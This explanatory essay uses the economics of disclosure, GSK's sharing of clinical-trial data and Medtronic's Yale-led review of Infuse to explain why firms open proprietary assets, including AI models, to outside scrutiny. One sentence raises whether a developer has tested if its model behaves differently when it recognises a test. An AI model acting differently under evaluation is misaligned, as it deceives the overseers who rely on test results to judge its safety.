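# Why firms voluntarily open proprietary research assets to external scrutiny: clinical-trial data and AI models

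## What firms can open to outsiders, and why economists expect some to stay silent

Drug companies and AI developers sell products whose quality outsiders find hard to judge. The best evidence about a medicine is in the records of its maker's clinical trials. For an AI model, it is in the model itself and the tests its developer ran before release. The firm owns this evidence and has had wide freedom to decide who else may see it. Some firms have voluntarily given outsiders access. In 2013 GSK, a British drug company, opened a system through which researchers could apply for detailed data from its trials, and many other drug companies now accept such applications. Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, and some give them to chosen testers before release. By the autumn of 2026, some hosted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access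 to its internal systems and staff.

Economists have long asked when sellers will reveal what they know about their own products. Their simplest answer, "nearly always", does not describe the drug or AI industry well. The reasons it fails help explain which firms open up.

### Trial records and AI models

A clinical trial produces records at three levels of detail. Summary results are the averages and counts that fit into a journal article, such as how many people took the drug, how they fared compared with those on placebo, and how many had each common side effect. The company reports the trial's methods and results to regulators in a clinical study report, which is often thousands of pages long. Patient-level data are the most detailed and consist of an anonymised record for each participant.

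A reader with only the summary can compare trials but must trust the company on everything else. With the study report, the reader can also check whether the company published the outcome it had planned to measure and see how it counted the people who dropped out. With patient-level data, a statistician can redo the analysis from the start, group the side effects differently, or pool several trials to look for a harm too rare to detect in a single trial.

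Companies have some much better reasons than others for keeping all this to themselves. Agreeing to join a trial does not mean agreeing to have one's medical history circulated, and anonymisation can fail. Competitors may learn from study reports how a company designs its trials and argues with regulators. A new analysis may also reveal a harm that the company missed or played down, which could lead to lawsuits. When a company cites privacy, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its real reason is fear of lawsuits.

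An AI model also has layers. Any customer can see its outputs. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever holds them can run, study and alter the model. The internals lie between these two layers and include anything one can observe about how the model works or was made: activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), unedited reasoning text, training data, monitoring records, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from a British defence think tank with Google's support, sort access into three levels. Black-box access means sending the model inputs and seeing only its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and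 the development documents. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if customers can reach it only through the developer's interface.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published AI research and interviewed researchers to find out how much outsiders can check at each level of access. Black-box access was enough for many tests of what a model can do, because those tests only require observing its behaviour. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how and why a model behaves as it does, often required researchers to inspect and change the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get access to the most capable models. Others could show that a model had some ability but could not say why, since the developer had not told them how it trained the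 model. These findings date from 2023, but a model's behaviour is probably still easier to study from outside than the causes of that behaviour.

Developers guard the deeper layers partly because they fear theft. Hurel and colleagues name seven kinds of security risk that come with outside evaluation, including model theft, tampering and compromised login credentials. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security, leaving evaluators without what they need for a proper assessment. The two industries differ considerably here, because a competitor who obtains a model's weights has the product, while a patent prevents competitors from selling a drug even if they have its trial data.

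### Who gets to look

How much a firm exposes is one choice, and to whom is another. The choice of audience forms a ladder with four rungs.

At the most open level, the firm publishes material that anyone can use, such as a trial summary or a downloadable open-weight model. The firm cannot choose who examines the material or take it back.

Under managed access, the firm shares the asset only with approved applicants, for an approved purpose, under a contract and often inside a secure computing environment. For trial data, the contract is a data use agreement, which sets out what an approved researcher may do. Bucknall and Trager proposed a comparable arrangement for AI, in which trusted researchers would use a special interface that gives them only the access their work requires. This would include some view of the model's internal scores and the ability to train it further.

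A less open option is to admit a single assessor chosen by the firm. The firm may show one trusted visitor material it would never publish, but the assessor may favor the firm that chose it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of quality ratings, gives the example of bond rating agencies. The company that issues a bond picks the agency and pays for the rating, so the agency has a motive to be generous in the hope of repeat business. Competition among agencies can increase this bias, because issuers shop around for the most generous rating, and agencies' concern for their reputations only sometimes limits it.

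At the lowest level of openness, only a regulator examines the firm's material. Regulators can have wide powers to demand documents. Drug regulators, for example, read study reports that independent scientists may never see. The public learns the regulator's decision and perhaps little else.

### Three motives for opening

A firm may open an asset so that people believe its claims about its product, because an outsider's confirmation is more credible than the firm's own word. Dranove and Jin trace this motive to the American electrical trade of 1894, when insurers set up a bureau that tested fittings for a fee, which let good manufacturers distinguish themselves from bad ones. A firm with this motive needs an outsider who could have reported bad results, because otherwise the confirmation adds no credibility.

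Firms may also open their assets to gain research help or customers. Outside scientists may find new uses for old trial data, and programmers who build on a free model may improve it or pay for the firm's other products. A firm with this motive wants many users but does not particularly need any of them to be critics.

A firm may also open its assets to outsiders to head off a government mandate. Dranove and Jin note that public disasters have repeatedly led governments to mandate disclosure, and a firm that expects a mandate may prefer to set its own rules first. Openness of this kind should last about as long as the threat of a mandate. In practice, firms act from a mix of motives and have good reason to advertise the first one, so the terms of access are probably better evidence of a firm's motives than its announcement.

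### The unravelling argument

The theory concerns firms that disclose in order to be believed. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples, but not how many are inside. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller who promises nothing gets the price of an empty box. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even as a monopolist. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who chooses which facts to show and a buyer who assumes the worst about the rest.

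Suppose five firms sell products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers. Each firm knows its product's value and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five values but not which firm has which, so they pay any silent firm the average value of the silent group. When all five are silent, that average is 60, so the firms at 80 and 100 disclose. The average for the remaining three is 40, so the firm at 60 discloses too. That lowers the average to 30, and the firm at 40 discloses. Only the firm at 20 has nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers can work out its value by elimination. Economists call this process unravelling, and if real markets worked this way, laws that force firms to disclose would be unnecessary.

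In real markets, firms often disclose less than the argument predicts. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants have not usually shown their hygiene reports until regulation required it, and that average hospitals seem not to publicize ratings that the best hospitals advertise. They count eight assumptions behind the argument, several of them strong. The failure of two of these assumptions matters most for trial data and AI models.

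One reason some firms stay silent is the cost of disclosure. Suppose disclosure costs each of the five firms 25, whether in legal work, security or secrets handed to rivals. When all five are silent, buyers value each at the average of 60. The firm worth 100 would net 75 by disclosing, so it does, and the average of the silent firms falls to 50. The firm worth 80 would net 55, so it discloses too. The remaining firms are worth 20, 40 and 60, with an average of 40. The firm worth 60 would net only 35 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and the process stops with three firms unrevealed. With so few firms, the stopping point depends a little on what buyers assume at the start. If they had assumed that the firm worth 60 would disclose, silence would have paid it only 30, and it would have disclosed. At a cost of 55, no firm discloses, because even the best would net 45, compared with 60 for staying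 silent.

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modeled such disclosure costs in 1983. Looking back on that work in *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) stressed that investors in the model assume withheld news is worse than disclosed news, yet firms still withhold it. He considered the release of proprietary information the most compelling of these costs, and it is also the one that AI developers have most reason to fear.

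The other reason firms may stay silent is that outsiders may not know whether they have any information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business. When outsiders are unsure what a manager knows, a manager with bad news can withhold it, because silence might also mean that the manager has no information.

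Suppose there are ten firms, two at each of the five values, and only one firm in each pair has tested its product. Proof is free again, but an untested firm has no proof to offer. The tested firms worth 60, 80 and 100 disclose their results. The tested firms worth 20 and 40 stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from the five untested firms. Those seven are worth about 51 on average, so a firm that knows its product is worth 20 can sell it for about 51. Similarly, outsiders cannot distinguish a drug company that never looked for a certain kind of liver damage from one that looked, found it and stayed silent. The same applies to an AI developer that may or may not have tested whether its model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

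Milgrom saw this gap in his own argument. In his model, the salesman discloses everything because the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom left undetectable concealment for later work, but he did analyse buyers who can absorb only a few facts out of many. The salesman then shows them the most favourable facts, and the buyers, knowing this, assume the rest are less favourable. A company has much the same opportunity to choose favourable facts when it summarises a trial report of thousands of pages or publishes a short table of an AI model's test scores.

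### Disclosing a result and permitting a search

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm knows the result and only has to decide whether to publish it. A company that hands over patient-level data or grants white-box access lets other people look for results it does not have, and it usually cannot be sure what they will find. Verrecchia similarly divides the accounting literature into work on managers who decide what to do with information they may already hold and work on the arrangements a firm would prefer before it knows the information.

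In the ten-firm market, an untested firm sells for about 51. Suppose it can test its product privately and publish only if it likes the result. Two times in five it finds a value of 20 or 40, says nothing, and still sells for 51; otherwise it publishes and sells for 60, 80 or 100. Its average price is about 69. If it instead lets an outsider run the test and publish whatever the result, the average is 60, with a one-in-five chance of selling for 20. Open scrutiny therefore raises the average price by about 9 compared with no testing, but private testing raises it by about another 9, so a firm that can test privately and withhold bad results will generally prefer to do so.

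In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model a firm that can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. If the law forces the firm to disclose whatever it learns, the value of learning is the firm's average profit when buyers know the true harm, minus its profit when everyone assumes average harm. That difference is positive because the firm can set a better price when the true harm is known. Learning is worth more under voluntary disclosure because the firm can withhold bad results. Firms therefore investigate less when disclosure is mandatory. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all of them.

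It is less clear whether this harms society. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had earlier concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation and that sellers should be required to disclose. In Polinsky and Shavell's 2010 model, if a firm must compensate every harm that its product causes, buyers no longer care about the risk, and the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome.

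Polinsky and Shavell write about a firm's own research, but their reasoning also applies to research by outsiders. A company that lets independent researchers in and allows them to publish freely is in effect subject to mandatory disclosure of whatever they find. One would expect it to admit fewer researchers than if it could control what they published, and to steer them away from the questions that worry it most.

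Some firms will still want outsiders to search their data or models, because few claims about a drug or a model are as easy to verify as the number of apples in Grossman's example. Grossman contrasts the apples with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can check. A company with good private results may need an independent expert to confirm them. The company would like the expert only to confirm the good results, but an expert with enough access to do that often has enough access to find bad ones.

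Refusing scrutiny can also hurt a firm. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have hunches about their own products, buyers will take a decision not to investigate as a sign of above-average risk. Makers of drugs and AI models surely have such hunches. A firm that turns researchers away may then face a weaker form of unravelling, as long as buyers notice the refusal and cannot attribute it to privacy or security. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome when owners know more than buyers before any investigation starts.

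*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows how someone can benefit from an investigation whose findings they cannot suppress. In its example, a prosecutor must report the full outcome of any investigation but may choose what to investigate. The judge thinks guilt is 30 percent likely and will acquit without further evidence. A perfectly thorough investigation leads to a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better with one that implicates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then leaves guilt and innocence equally likely, and the judge convicts. This raises the conviction rate to 60 percent, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

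The prosecutor gains because the judge would otherwise have acquitted, so unfavorable evidence can't make the outcome worse. A drug company that doctors have stopped trusting is in roughly that position, and so is an AI developer that cannot sell to hospitals or banks without outside assurance. A developer whose model already sells well is not in that position, because its customers are already buying and a search could only put them off. The result also depends heavily on who designs the search, and Kamenica and Gentzkow let the prosecutor choose any investigation. No company has that much control over a statistician with the full patient-level data or a researcher with the model's weights, who can run tests the company never thought of. It can regain some control through a contract that specifies which questions are approved, which tools the researcher may bring, and who reads the findings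 before publication.

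## GSK: from a lawsuit over Paxil to sharing patient-level data

In May 2013 GSK became the first drug company to run its own system for giving outside researchers patient-level data. It had spent much of the previous decade in legal trouble over trial results it had withheld. In 2004 a lawsuit pushed it to take its first big step towards openness. No law required the steps it took in 2012 and 2013, and people still disagree about why it took them.

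### The Paxil suit and the public register

GSK sells the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and as Seroxat in Britain. On 2 June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company for fraud over its marketing of Paxil for children (CNN/Money, *Spitzer sues Glaxo over Paxil*, 2004). He accused GSK of suppressing data from at least four trials in adolescents (Dyer, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*, 2004). Kondro (*New standard of disclosure set*, 2004) reported that Spitzer's evidence included a leaked confidential memo indicating that the company had withheld negative findings.

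GSK reacted within days, posting the full results of its Paxil trials in children and adolescents on 10 June. On 18 June it announced a plan to put trial data for all its medicines online. In August it settled for $2.5 million. American Medical News (2004) reported that GSK called the accusations "unfounded" and said it wanted to avoid the cost and time of defending itself. A spokesperson gave Kondro a different reason, a sense of civic responsibility. In Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline settles Paxil related suit*, another spokesperson presented the settlement as a formal timetable for what GSK had already said it would do.

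The consent order, as quoted in Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*, gave GSK until the end of 2005 to post summaries of the trials it had completed since 27 December 2000. GSK also had to post summaries of older trials if they were likely to matter to a doctor's judgment. According to Kondro, GSK had to keep the register for ten years, post results within ten months of a drug's first sale, and advertise the register in medical journals. The summaries had to cover side effects, changes of method during a trial, and trials that stopped early.

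The register was valuable mainly because it was complete. A full list of trials makes a missing result stand out, which removes much of the uncertainty that, in Dye's argument, lets managers withhold bad news. For *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, researchers downloaded 371 summaries of paroxetine studies from the register in March 2013. They wrote that, given the terms of the lawsuit, they had no concerns about publication bias.

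GSK announced its plan for a register sixteen days after Spitzer sued, so the plan is weak evidence that the company would have acted without him. But GSK faced other pressures too. Kondro notes that a committee of leading medical editors had decided to stop publishing unregistered trials, and that the American Medical Association had asked the government for a compulsory register. A hostile commentary on Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, says that Glaxo Wellcome had endorsed the registration of all trials around 1999. GSK, formed when Glaxo Wellcome merged with SmithKline Beecham, drew back from that position.

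### What outsiders found in the register

GSK planned to start posting trial results in September 2004, beginning with 65 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Within three years, two researchers at the Cleveland Clinic had used the register to link the drug to heart attacks.

Regulators had approved Avandia (rosiglitazone) because it lowered blood sugar. The early trials were too small to show its effect on the heart, although cardiovascular disease causes more than 65 percent of deaths among people with diabetes. To address this gap, Nissen and Wolski (2007) pooled the results of many trials in a meta-analysis, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*. They screened 116 trials and found 48 that met their criteria, including a randomised comparison group and more than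 24 weeks of treatment. They excluded six that had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, which left 42 trials with about 27,800 patients.

The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with rosiglitazone as with placebo or other treatments (95 percent confidence interval, 1.03 to 1.98). The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64, but its interval, 0.98 to 2.74, was consistent with no difference. The absolute risk was small. NEJM Clinician puts the baseline heart attack rate at 0.6 percent, so the estimate implies two or three extra heart attacks per thousand patients.

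The raw totals show no increase in heart attacks with rosiglitazone. There were 86 among 15,560 patients on the drug and 72 among 12,283 in the comparison groups, or about 0.55 percent against 0.59 percent. But the trials split their patients between the groups in different proportions, and one large trial gave comparison drugs to twice as many people as it gave rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared the groups within each trial before combining the results, which is the right approach. The number of events was small, though, and they acknowledged that reclassifying a few could have changed the result.

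Nissen and Wolski had found 35 of the 42 trials through GSK's register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. Without the register, they would probably have missed more than half of their trials. But the register contained only summaries, so they could not see when each heart attack happened or whether a patient who had a heart attack also died. They wrote that the summaries were not enough for a robust assessment, and that GSK should give its source data to an outside academic centre.

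In June 2007 the head of the FDA, the American drug regulator, said it would strengthen Avandia's cardiovascular warnings, although the agency still called the risk unclear (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2007). Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis in 2010 and judged that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. The drug later left the European market, and American regulators limited its use, according to Pharmafile's *GSK to pay ‘unprecedented’ $3 billion fraud charge* (2012). In November 2013 the FDA eased its limits after a re-examination of a large trial called RECORD found no increase in heart attacks. The 2007 alarm may therefore have been exaggerated or even false.

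Outsiders could use the summaries to raise concerns but not to determine whether those concerns were justified. GSK later cited this as a reason to share more data.

### The 2012 settlement and the offer of patient-level data

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion. Two concerned the labelling and promotion of the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin, and the third was for failing to report safety data about Avandia to the FDA. The sums below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

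| Conduct | Criminal | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting Paxil, Wellbutrin and other drugs for unapproved uses, and paying kickbacks to doctors | $757 million | $1,043 million |
| Avandia: unreported safety data (criminal) and misleading safety claims (civil) | $243 million | $657 million |
| Underpaying rebates to Medicaid, a public health insurance programme | none | $300 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | $2,000 million |

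Avandia accounted for about $900 million, and most of the rest was for marketing. The marketing of Paxil, though, depended partly on secrecy. Prosecutors alleged that GSK had helped prepare and distribute a journal article that presented a failed trial in young people as a success, and that it had not made available data from two other trials in which the drug also failed. Apart from the three criminal charges, the government's claims remained allegations. GSK also signed a five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general that required, among many other things, transparency in its research practices and publication policies. The department's summary does not mention patient-level data.

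Three months later, on 11 October 2012, GSK's chief executive, Andrew Witty, announced that the company would share anonymised patient-level data from trials of both approved and failed drugs. KFF's *GlaxoSmithKline To Make Clinical Trial Data Available To Other Researchers* collects press reports in which researchers welcomed the plan but brought up the settlement. In *Uncloaking Clinical Trials*, Mole pointed out that GSK would still control access because it would assemble the panel that decided on requests.

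In February 2013 GSK became the first drug company to support AllTrials, a new campaign for companies to register every trial and publish its results and study report. GSK already had almost 5,000 result summaries online. It now promised to add clinical study reports going back to the company's formation in 2000. Ben Goldacre, a leader of the campaign who wrote *Bad Pharma*, a book highly critical of the industry, had met Witty a few days earlier. In Pharmafile's *GSK announces AllTrials support* (2013), he says he does not believe GSK's promise is "mere lip service", though he will wait for proof. The industry's European trade body, however, had already opposed what it called "indiscriminate" transparency, and the British one said that each company should decide for itself.

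GSK's request system opened in May 2013 with data from more than 200 studies. *Do The Right Thing* (Koberstein, 2013) describes how it worked, based on an interview with Perry Nisen, a senior GSK scientist. Researchers submitted a proposal, and an expert committee set up by GSK decided whether to approve it. Successful applicants signed a data use agreement and analysed the data on a system built with the software company SAS. GSK hoped other companies would join, and its system grew into a platform that many of them share.

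### The reanalysis of Study 329

The early applicants included some of GSK's fiercest critics, who wanted the data from Study 329. SmithKline Beecham had run this eight-week trial in the 1990s, comparing paroxetine with placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with major depression. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors reported that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated.

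*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) describes what it took to check that claim. In June 2013, researchers from a project to correct misreported trials asked GSK whether it would correct any of its own. GSK did not offer to, and later wrote that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". The researchers then applied to do the work themselves, submitting an analysis plan on 28 October that GSK approved on 4 December. GSK must have known that an adverse finding was likely, since one member of the team, David Healy, had been an expert witness for people suing it over paroxetine, and lawyers in a class action over Study 329 had paid another, Jon Jureidini, for his analysis.

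The clinical study report was already public, and GSK's new system gave the team the patient-level data. While studying harms, the team noticed that some side effects in the report's patient narratives were missing from its data tables. They asked for the case report forms, the original pages where clinic staff had recorded each participant's progress. According to the commentary on Mad in America, GSK at first refused. After long negotiations, it released about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop.

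The team called this interface "the periscope". They could see one page at a time and could not print, annotate or sort the forms. In practice only one person could do the reading, with a second reviewer for backup. Reading 93 of the 275 forms took about a thousand hours, and at least a thousand pages were missing from those 93. The team member working on efficacy, a retired clinician, had to copy and cross-check several spreadsheets on one cramped screen. Over two years the team exchanged more than 250,000 words of email.

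The team found that neither drug worked better than placebo. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo. The differences were not statistically significant, and the trial's protocol had treated four points as the smallest difference that mattered. These figures matched those in the company's study report. The 2001 article had reached a more favorable conclusion by reporting four outcomes that were not in the protocol. According to the study report, these outcomes came from an analysis plan that the company had drawn up before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. The team repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

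The number of harms reported varied widely between sources. For the 93 patients on paroxetine, the 2001 article listed 265 adverse events, the study report 338, and the reanalysis 481. The article left out events that affected fewer than 5 percent of patients and mostly recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term from the company's coding system. It counted five patients on paroxetine who had been suicidal or had harmed themselves. The study report documented seven, and the reanalysis found 11, compared with two of the 87 patients on placebo. The study report had missed 14 percent of the adverse events among paroxetine patients in the forms the team managed to read.

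The efficacy result is solid, since the company's own figures support it. The exact number of suicidal patients is less certain. Le Noury and colleagues coded events without knowing who had taken which drug, but they acknowledge that some cases were open to interpretation. They also ran no statistical tests on harms. They needed only the public study report to reanalyse efficacy, but reanalysing harms required more detailed documents than GSK had planned to share.

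GSK stressed that it had helped the researchers and said their findings fitted the long-standing view that drugs like paroxetine raise the risk of suicidal behaviour in young people, according to a press report in WAMES's *Seroxat study under reported harmful effects on young people*. This was easy for GSK to say because Paxil's label had carried a warning about suicidal thinking since 2004, and the company had pleaded guilty in 2012 to charges over its promotion for under-18s. Like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, GSK had little to lose from the investigation, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of how it would treat critics of a drug that was still selling well.

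The journal that published the 2001 article has never retracted it, but attached an expression of concern in September 2025 after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge has since dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

### Why GSK opened up

The simplest explanation is that GSK needed to repair its reputation. Witty made his offer three months after the guilty plea, and Nisen told Koberstein that Witty had always treated trust as central to his leadership and transparency as one of the main ways to build it. GSK gives a different account in public. In a letter to Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish doctor and critic of the industry, it described a "transparency and access journey" that began with online trial results in 2004. According to the commentary on Mad in America, the letter left out New York's fraud suit and the $3 billion.

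Nisen also said that sharing data was "the right thing to do". There is some evidence that GSK believed this, because by then it had been sharing data from trials of malaria and tuberculosis medicines for about a decade. But such medicines earn little, so a bad result would have cost the company less. The policy continued after Witty stepped down in 2017, which suggests that it did not rest on his convictions alone, although GSK would have found it embarrassing to stop after praising its own openness for years.

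GSK may also have wanted to act before regulators did. The European Medicines Agency was already planning how to release trial data itself. In RAPS's *GSK to Publish Results of All Clinical Trials Conducted since Company's Founding* (2013), the industry blogger Paul Ivsin said that no law would require GSK's study reports "anytime soon", but that their publication seemed inevitable and GSK may have brought it forward by two or three years. If so, GSK gave up little by acting early and gained a chance to shape the rules. The European agency planned to decide on releases itself, but Nisen wanted an independent custodian to screen data requests across the industry, and warned that without such protections, unqualified people could use GSK's data to make unscientific claims about a drug's benefits and risks.

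Part of Nisen's scientific case for sharing data was that it would help GSK get data from others. GSK's scientists wanted to pool trials across companies, for example to study how patients respond to placebo, and he argued that "you have to give a little to get more back". He also complained that outsiders' meta-analyses of GSK's trials were often negative and of poor quality because they lacked the company's data. Sharing could also produce findings favourable to GSK. *A mega-analysis of fixed-dose trials reveals dose-dependency*, which used adult paroxetine data provided by GSK, found that the antidepressant effect depended on the dose, as one would expect of a drug that works.

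These motives are compatible, and GSK probably had all of them. The scandals and the expected European rules explain the timing best, because the scientific and moral arguments would have been just as good in 2005. GSK's internal papers from 2012 could show how much each motive mattered. Without those papers, one could compare how often GSK approved requests from critics and from friendly researchers. One could also check whether companies with no recent scandal began sharing data at the same time as GSK. If they did, the need to repair a reputation cannot be the main explanation.

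According to GSK's *Data transparency*, the company has published more than 2,700 full study reports since 2013. In 2022 it switched to posting only a synopsis of each, explaining that European and Canadian regulators now released the reports under policies that matched its own commitment, and that it would focus on improving transparency in other areas. One would expect this of a company that had published mainly to stay ahead of regulators, but a company sincerely committed to transparency might also stop duplicating what regulators were doing. If GSK never submits a trial to those regulators, the public may now see only a synopsis, which would not have been enough for the team that reanalysed Study 329.

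Patient-level data make a better test of GSK's motives, because regulators do not publish them. GSK still accepts requests for them.

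## Medtronic: paying a university to have one disputed product re-examined

Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, tried giving up the kind of control that GSK later kept by building its own request system and setting up the committee that ruled on applications. In August 2011, two years before GSK's system opened, Medtronic agreed to give Yale University its trial data on one disputed product, and it paid Yale to have two other institutions re-examine the product. The Yale group that ran the project later took charge of requests for trial data held by Johnson & Johnson, a much larger company.

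### The dispute over Infuse

Infuse is a bone-growth protein, rhBMP-2, on a collagen sponge. Surgeons use it to fuse vertebrae in people with damaged spines. The older method takes bone from the patient's hip, which can cause pain and complications, so a protein that worked as well would be an improvement. The FDA approved Infuse in 2002 for one type of operation, in which the surgeon reaches the lower spine from the front. According to MPR News' *Senate* (2012), it became an $800 million a year product, and surgeons widely used it in procedures that regulators had not approved.

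*A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 trials* (Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner, 2011) examined 13 papers on early trials funded by Medtronic, covering 780 patients who had received the protein. The papers attributed no adverse events to it. Carragee and his colleagues compared them with the FDA's summaries of trial data, later studies and other databases, and estimated the true rate of adverse events at 10 to 50 percent, depending on the type of operation. The harms included infection, bone growing in the wrong place and, after neck surgery, complications that could be life-threatening. They also argued that the design of some trials had put the hip graft at a disadvantage.

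Carragee edited *The Spine Journal*, which devoted an issue to the subject in June 2011. In *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery* (2011), the Swedish orthopaedic researcher Aspenberg concluded that several of the company-funded papers were "deliberately deceitful".

Medtronic's payments to doctors had already drawn investigations by Congress and the Justice Department, according to Star Tribune's *Medtronic enlists Yale to review bone product* (2011). The Senate Finance Committee opened an inquiry into Infuse in the same month as the journal's special issue. In October 2012, it reported in *Baucus-Grassley Investigation into Medtronic Reveals Manipulated Studies, Close Financial Ties with Researchers* that the company's staff had edited and partly written the papers without telling the journals' readers, and that Medtronic had paid the physician authors about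 $210 million since 1996. In one email exchange, an employee advised against publishing a full list of possible side effects in a 2005 article. Medtronic disputed much of the report.

### The arrangement with Yale

Medtronic turned to Yale within weeks of the journal's attack. An executive told the Star Tribune that the company wanted an unbiased third party "instead of getting into a point-by-point debate" with its critics. Medtronic chose a group led by Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who campaigned for openness in research. The group's new Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project took on Infuse as its first case.

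Medtronic (2011) announced a grant of about $2.5 million to cover the reviews, their oversight and data management. It promised to give Yale all its patient-level data on the protein, published or not, and to play no part in choosing the reviewers or steering committee, conducting the reviews, or deciding how Yale released the data. Other researchers would be able to apply for the same data once the reviews were finished.

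*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. Yale invited proposals and picked two centres that specialise in reviewing medical evidence, one at Oregon Health & Science University and the other at the University of York in England. Neither had a financial interest in Infuse. Yale gave both the same aims, which included checking whether Medtronic's trials had been published selectively, so Medtronic was paying for a check on its own honesty as well as on its product.

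In December 2011 the teams received data from 17 trials with 2,091 participants, about half of whom had been given the protein. They also received the trial protocols, internal reports and 1,229 adverse event reports submitted to the FDA. Low and colleagues call this the full set of Medtronic's data on the protein. The Star Tribune had reported that Yale would get patient data from 44 studies, but that count may have included other kinds of studies.

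Each team wrote its own protocol, and neither saw the other's methods or findings before publication. The teams had no direct contact with Medtronic and sent their questions through a coordinator at Yale. According to *Yale-Medtronic Experience*, a set of slides by Medtronic's chief scientific officer, Richard Kuntz, the company's staff could explain how Medtronic had conducted a study or what an item of data meant, but could not discuss the reviewers or their methods.

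The teams delivered their drafts in August 2012. A Medtronic representative was among the peer reviewers, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to stay out of the reviews, but the company could only comment. Each team wrote its own article for the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The journal published both in June 2013, and Yale posted the full reports at the same time. The work took almost two years instead of the planned six months.

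### What the two teams found

*Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (Simmonds, Brown and Heirs, 2013) reports the York results, and *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion* (Fu, Selph and colleagues) reports the Oregon results. The table compares the protein with standard treatment, usually a hip graft, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Some of the Oregon figures come from Low and colleagues.

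| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 12, of which 11 were Medtronic's | 13 |
| Successful fusion at two years | 12% higher (2% to 23%) | No significant difference: 5% higher (12% lower to 24% higher) from the front, 16% higher (4% lower to 41% higher) from the back |
| Relative risk of cancer at two years | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Relative risk of cancer at four years | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

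The York team concluded that the protein helped bones fuse but reduced pain too little to matter to patients. On a 100-point disability scale, patients who received it scored 3.5 points better after two years, but they were more likely to have pain soon after the operation. The Oregon team found no proven advantage over a bone graft and had difficulty saying when a surgeon should use the protein. In neck operations, the team found more wound complications and trouble swallowing among patients who received it.

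York and Oregon disagree about fusion mostly because they grouped the patients differently. York pooled every type of operation, while Oregon analysed each type separately, which left fewer patients in each comparison and widened the margins of error. Oregon's two estimates lie on either side of York's, so the data look much the same in both analyses.

The teams nearly agree about the cancer risk at four years: both estimates suggest a doubling but are also consistent with no increase. Oregon's two-year figure is more alarming, but it is based on a small number of cancers of many different types, so it is more a reason for further study than evidence that the protein causes cancer.

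Both teams confirmed the critics' main charge, that the published papers had left out harms. The University of York's *Adverse events under-reported* (2013) reports a separate comparison of the trial records with the literature. Only about 18.5 percent of the adverse events recorded in the randomised trials had been published, and for the protein in its licensed form the figure was 10.5 percent. The missing data made little difference to the estimates of benefit, so a surgeon who relied on the journals would have been badly informed mainly about Infuse's safety.

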